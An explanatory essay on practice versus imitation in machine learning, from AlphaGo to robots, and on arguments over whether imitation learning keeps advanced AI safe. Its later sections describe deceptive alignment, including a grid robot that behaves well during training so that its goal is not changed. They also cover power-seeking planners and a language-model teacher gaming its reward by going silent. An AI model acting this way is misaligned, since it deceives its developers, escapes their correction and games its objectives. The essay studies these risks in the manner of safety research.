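Practice can improve a program greatly when trials are very easy to run, as in the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. The researchers first trained a network to predict human moves from 30 million positions, and it matched the human's choice in 57% of positions it hadn't seen. They then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It went on to win more than 80% of its games against the network trained only on human moves.

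The human-trained network was the weaker player by itself, but it was still useful. AlphaGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and the search worked better when this network suggested the moves to examine. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a network that played at random. For every move, the program used the network's suggestions to search ahead, and the search usually found a stronger move than the network's first choice. Training then made the network more likely to suggest the moves the search had favoured, and better at predicting who would win. The improved network made the search stronger,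 and the cycle repeated.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute its power to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The score alone doesn't establish that, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test on identical data, two design changes each improved playing strength by about 600 rating points. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

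For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on human games. The self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours, but the human-trained network still predicted human moves better. It chose the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days and 51.3% for a larger self-taught network after 40 days.

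Better prediction of human moves thus went with weaker play. This doesn't always hold. Among the networks trained on human games in the 2016 paper, small gains in prediction accuracy produced large gains in strength. A player that copies its demonstrators poorly improves as it copies them more closely, but one that is already stronger than they are must sometimes choose different moves, and each of those counts as a prediction error.

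Few tasks are like Go, where the rules give the program a perfect simulator and an exact score for every game. One robot folding 4.9 million garments at the median speed of Sunday's laundry robot would need about 21 years.

### What demonstrations still contribute

For most tasks, practice is useless until the learner succeeds occasionally. Suppose a task takes ten decisions, each with one right option out of ten, and the reward comes at the end. A learner that chooses at random succeeds once in ten billion attempts. A cloned policy that makes each decision correctly 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts ($0.8^{10}$), so 20 attempts would give it about two successes to learn from.

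Demonstrations can also provide places to start practising. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* begins some practice episodes partway through a recorded demonstration. In the ten-decision task, a learner that starts one decision from the end succeeds by chance one time in ten. It can then practise from earlier points, with only a little more to learn each time. As the 2017 paper points out, this requires restarting from a chosen situation, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

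AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because each of its games had a winner. Even when both players choose moves at random, one wins and the other loses, so the first game already gives the network something to learn from. A robot that moves its gripper at random over a T-shirt will probably never fold it, so it would have no success to learn from.

Demonstrations also show parts of the task that the reward leaves out. A reward for a finished espresso doesn't specify which cloth to wipe the machine with or how hard to push the filter holder. A policy that starts from demonstrations already does these things roughly as people do, and keeps doing so unless another way earns more reward during practice.

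### What the outcome signal costs

How practical it is to learn by trial and error depends on what happens when the machine fails. A badly folded shirt wastes a few minutes, but a self-driving car can't learn to avoid pedestrians by hitting them, and a medical model can't try out doses on patients. A simulator removes the danger, provided its errors don't matter much for the task. Li and colleagues' arm learned in simulation before it moved in the real world, but a simulator can't easily reproduce how a patient reacts to bad news.

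People also have to produce the signal. In all the real-robot methods described here, people judged whether each practice attempt had succeeded, and Amin and colleagues also list resetting the scene as human work. Judging is easier than demonstrating, but the standard has to cover everything that matters. RECAP's reward favours speed among successful episodes, so if the definition of a well-folded shirt doesn't mention stretched collars, pulling harder to finish sooner can earn more reward even when it stretches the collar.

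Errors in the value estimates also cause problems, because the action with the highest score tends to be overrated. If 64 candidate actions are equally good and the value network's errors are random, the highest-scoring action will be overrated by about 2.3 times the typical error. The problem gets worse with more candidates, and with unfamiliar actions, for which the errors are larger.

Giridhar and colleagues blame this effect for a failed experiment. They generated candidates by adding jerky random noise to the cloned policy's action, then used the value network to choose among them. This succeeded in 89.5% of episodes, compared with 90% for the cloned policy alone. Smoother noise, which kept the candidates closer to movements in the training data, gave 93%. The explanation is plausible, but each figure comes from 200 episodes, so the two kinds of noise differ by only seven successes.

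Chen and colleagues' results show more clearly how much the scores matter. A policy trained on the lowest-scoring corrections instead of the highest averaged 48% success, compared with 63% for one trained without any corrections. Their program also produced some corrections after the task had become impossible. In eight such failed attempts, 18% of the frames after the mistake passed every check and went into training, although these frames made up only about 7% of all the corrections.

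The divergence penalty $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the demonstrator, partly to limit how far the policy can exploit an error. The penalty also limits how far the policy can improve. The more a developer relaxes it, the less sure they can be that the machine will do only what people do.

New trials can correct an overrated action. The robot tries it, the attempt fails, and the next round of training lowers the action's estimated value. More trials don't help if the definition of success is wrong. If the definition ignores stretched collars, a robot that stretches every collar will keep receiving full marks, and practice will make it faster without correcting the fault.

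## Whether imitation makes an AI system safe

A laundry robot that practises for speed may start stretching collars, but one that only copies its operators will probably handle shirts about as gently as they do. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to far more capable systems. If a system does only what a person would do in its place, it should share people's limits, including limits on the harm they are willing to cause.

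### The case that copies of people wouldn't cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this argument to human extinction. They consider a very advanced system that has learned only to predict what people do. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would let humanity die out. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a poor imitation of a person. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so they conclude that it would very probably not do this.

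The conclusion doesn't imply that a copy would be honest or harmless. It also doesn't apply to systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods, which Cohen and Hutter consider a real extinction risk.

Vasco Grilo (2024) posted parts of an earlier version on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is weak evidence of what people would do if they could. Barnett would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's broad consent, given the chance. He agrees that imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubts that it will produce very powerful systems. Grilo replied that people want extra wealth less as they get richer and usually gain power gradually, so a system that imitated them well wouldn't try to seize power.

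Barnett's objection weakens the argument's case against tyranny more than its case against extinction. Nobody in the recordings has the power to take over the world, so the training loss doesn't determine what a copy would do with that power. But the recordings contain a great deal of evidence that people want their families and friends to live.

### A copy that plans without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) doubts that training would produce an exact copy. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible network that favours simple explanations should learn something close to human planning, but it may get the details wrong. A person plans only so far ahead and is satisfied at some point, and the network might learn to plan without those limits.

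Suppose an office manager orders paper whenever the shelf is nearly empty. The goal "keep the shelf full" is simpler than "keep the shelf full with a reasonable amount of effort". A powerful planner with the simpler goal would have a reason to take control of the paper supplier. Krueger was very uncertain about how much this matters, and noted that small errors in a copy might be harmless.

Cohen replied in *Just Imitate Humans?* that the recordings would quickly rule out such a planner, because people don't behave that way. Suppose that wherever a limited planner and an unlimited one differ, the limited one gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5 and the unlimited one gives it 0.01. Each such action multiplies the odds in favour of the limited planner by 50, and ten multiply them by about $10^{17}$. If a learner halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit needed to describe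 it, ten such actions are enough to favour the limited planner even if its description is 56 bits longer.

Krueger called this "a very good argument" but pointed out that neural networks don't weigh every explanation in this way. A network might suddenly learn to plan and learn people's limits only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter reply in their paper that training favours whatever fits the data best, so an advanced learner would correct the error. They add that people's limits are visible throughout the data, so a network would need a cumbersome exception to plan like a person in most situations and without limits in a few.

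In pure behaviour cloning, the network doesn't act during training, so Krueger's dangerous period matters only if someone stops training too early and runs the network. A harder possibility to exclude is that the two planners never differ in the recordings. Both might order paper the same way every week and differ only when the system gains control of the company's bank account. Cohen and Hutter's reply depends on the network applying people's limits from other situations to this one.

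### Planning inside a predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain the ability to reason that way. The worry is that this ability could be used for some other goal, and gaining control over people would help with almost any goal.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning procedure needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects. Suppose a copy simulates a person planning how to manufacture computers by sending emails. The procedure produces a list of emails, but the copy sends one only if its final output is to send it, and training pushes that output towards what the person would do.

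Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction may require decisions about what to think about, so part of the network might pursue accuracy as a goal and seek more computing power. Cohen and Hutter also reply to this argument. They say that this part's choices would only ever have affected the calculation it belongs to. A model of the world in which those choices affect nothing else would be simpler and would fit its experience just as well, so training would not lead it to treat its choices as a way to influence the outside world.

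These replies show that the ability to plan isn't dangerous by itself. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how the planning procedure would get a different goal and then control the network's output.

Yudkowsky (2023) makes another point that is harder to dismiss. He argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting all the text on the internet keeps getting harder past the level of human intelligence. A chemist who writes down the colour of a solution only has to look at it, but a model that predicts the sentence has to work out the chemistry. A network could therefore develop abilities that the writers lacked, even if its text usually resembles theirs. If so, Barnett can't rely on imitators being weak, and safety depends much more on how accurately they copy people's aims.

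### Good behaviour only during training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system with the wrong goal might behave well throughout training. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

In one example, a robot moves around a small grid for five episodes. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The first two episodes are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the developers change its goal to A. A robot that goes straight to B reaches it only once. A robot that goes to A in both training episodes keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. A robot that knew this would do what the developers wanted until training ended.

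Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of being changed will eventually end. They argue that deceptive alignment is possible and treat its likelihood as a separate question.

Cohen and Hutter object that the example is about an agent trained on rewards, and that nobody has given a similar example for imitation. They also doubt that a hidden goal would survive training. A deceptive copy would need one part that predicts human actions and another that decides whether to use the predictions. During training, the second part would always decide to use them, so a fixed "yes" could replace it. Its weights would be more useful for prediction, and training would gradually change them to serve that purpose. Cohen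 and Hutter don't consider this argument decisive, because it depends on the network's design and the two parts might share weights.

They also argue that the network doesn't need to represent a world that continues after the current calculation. That seems plausible for Cowling's robot arm but less so for a language model, whose training text includes descriptions of how developers train and release language models. The condition about goals is harder to meet, because predicting the next action doesn't require a goal that lasts beyond the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it isn't clear when training would encourage such a goal.

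Paul Christiano has suggested a stranger way for predictions to go wrong. A powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert false data at a critical moment to influence our world. If it gave that hypothesis enough weight, its predictions would include the false data. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis that accounts for the same data without the beings is simpler. Christiano thinks his argument may or may not hold for the systems people will actually build.

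### A copy that asks when it is unsure

Most of these replies assume that the copy is accurate, but ordinary behaviour cloning can't guarantee accuracy in unfamiliar situations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that queries the demonstrator for an action when it can't reliably predict what they would do.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, each with a weight for how likely it is to be the demonstrator's. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the action well. It then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far, the probabilities that the imitator takes action $a$ or asks for help are

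$$\hat\pi(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \text{ kept}} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad P(\text{ask} \mid h) = 1 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid h)$$

When it asks, the demonstrator chooses the action. The table shows what happens if the imitator keeps two candidates for the courier's policy.

| Situation | First candidate takes A or B | Second candidate takes A or B | Imitator takes A | Imitator takes B | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
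| Familiar address | 70% or 30% | 60% or 40% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar address | 99% or 1% | 1% or 99% | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Suppose the demonstrator's true policy is on the list with a starting weight of $w$. The probability that the imitator always keeps it is at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as the imitator keeps that policy, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If we also count the actions the demonstrator chooses when asked, no action becomes more than twice as likely at any step, so an action the demonstrator would never take has a probability of zero.

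Small increases can multiply over a long run, so the guarantee for a whole run is weaker. Cohen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability of any event when the imitator acts. As the event's probability when the demonstrator acts approaches zero, so does this limit, but very slowly.

One test of the imitator simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each client, the agent has a fixed probability of asking for each of four features, such as vegetarian food or a Michelin star. Each of these 12 probabilities has three possible values, which gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, candidate policies. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the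 imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

The theory can't predict such a low number. If $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t q_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The simulation has 17 possible actions and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. If all the candidates start with equal weights, the right-hand side of the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The sum can't exceed the number of steps, so the bound guarantees that questions eventually become rare but doesn't usefully estimate when. With these settings, the limit on harmful events is also loose, falling below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in $10^{10^{19}}$ runs. Cohen and colleagues say that better bounds may exist.

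The assumptions are demanding too. The list must include the demonstrator's exact policy, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic in many settings, and choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of $w$. The demonstrator must also be available to answer questions. A travel agent can take an hour to reply, but someone supervising a car may have less than a second.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But the rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to systems that also have to earn a reward. These systems mostly follow an ordinary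 learning method and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

### Copying harmful behaviour

Even a system that imitates people perfectly is only as safe as the people it imitates. In the forum discussion, Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people want most or all of humanity to die, and that someone could train a system to imitate them. Grilo replied that such groups are unlikely to have the resources to train the most powerful models. That makes extinction less likely, but it doesn't address the risk that a system will copy ordinary crimes, which many people commit.

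Rare behaviour matters more at scale. If people respond to a certain kind of request with fraud one time in 10,000, a faithful copy that handles a million such requests a day will commit about 100 frauds a day. Developers can choose their demonstrators, and Cohen suggested recording well-adjusted people who try to follow instructions. This is practical for a robot arm, but language models learn from text by millions of people whom nobody has screened.

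A language model may also imitate people's descriptions of AI instead of people's own behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Training on more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave in noticeably more misaligned ways. Training on more documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them.

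This result complicates Cohen and Hutter's argument, because they assume that the system imitates a person. A model that continues a story about a dangerous AI is imitating the story's author, and Cohen and Hutter reply that no human author could write a plan for taking over the world that would really work. But a model could still do a lot of damage by following a plan that fails.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

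A person can't demonstrate a task beyond human ability, so a safe imitator may not be useful enough to replace riskier systems. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano proposes imitating a person who has AI assistants. The assistants also learn by imitating a person with assistants, so each improvement in them can help the person give better demonstrations. In chess, the person might use one assistant to evaluate moves and another to identify important features of a position. The person would demonstrate those smaller tasks as well as the choice of move.

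If this worked, the system could become much better than an unaided person while a person still guided every step. Christiano says such a process could "in principle" go well past human level, but he describes several difficulties.

- The person has to add something valuable. In some games, the process would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an expensive person in the middle.
- The demonstrations cost a lot, because each project needs new recordings of people working with assistants. Tasks like driving also leave no time to consult them.
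- The system may be able to do a task only by methods that a person can't follow. The person then has to find a method that both can use, a harder version of the problem with the block-stacking robot.
- A single step can be hard to judge. A learner might easily tell a winning game from a losing one but be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. Christiano suggests that demonstrators explain why they chose each step.

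Errors could also build up. If an assistant copies its demonstrator slightly wrongly and the next demonstrator relies on its advice, the next assistant may learn from a flawed demonstration. A guarantee for one round therefore gets weaker with every round. To catch these errors, demonstrators would have to notice bad advice about problems they couldn't solve alone.

### Adding reinforcement learning

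Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only systems trained purely by imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents, held close to an imitative model by a penalty on their Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. The paper shows that this penalty may not keep a very capable agent's behaviour close to people's.

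A careful imitator can't rule out everything people wouldn't do, especially in a new situation. Suppose the demonstrator would never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that always takes it has a divergence from the imitator of only $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, although its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. If the action leads to more reward, the agent may take it despite the penalty for diverging from the imitator. Researchers have proved that, for an idealised imitator, an agent could wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then earn nearly the maximum reward with only a small divergence. More training data would increase the divergence required extremely slowly.

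Another experiment trained a language model, Mixtral, to act as a teacher. Its reward depended on how positive the student's replies were, and its total divergence from the original model in each conversation could not exceed 20 nats. The teacher learned to leave most of its turns empty. The student then usually gave empty replies too, which the scoring program rated as neutral, at 0.5. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons.

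Even with a limit of 10 nats, which made silence less common, the judge preferred the original model in 85% of comparisons. That limit lets an agent always do something that the original model does once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers go silent even that often, so the trained agent was probably closer to the original model than to the people that model imitates. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, since a silent teacher is harmless and the system was too weak to find an elaborate strategy.

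Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest measuring the agent's divergence from the imitator that asks for help. As long as that imitator keeps the demonstrator's true policy on its list, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An agent that stays close to it must therefore stay at least as close to the demonstrator. But the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model. The researchers also expect the limit on divergence to reduce performance, though they think a system could still become moderately superhuman.

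Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over long periods, but not to put the same burdens on systems that only imitate. Regulators would then have to consider all of a model's training. A language model that first learns from human text and then practises long tasks for a reward falls outside Cohen and Hutter's safety argument, even if most of its training was imitation.
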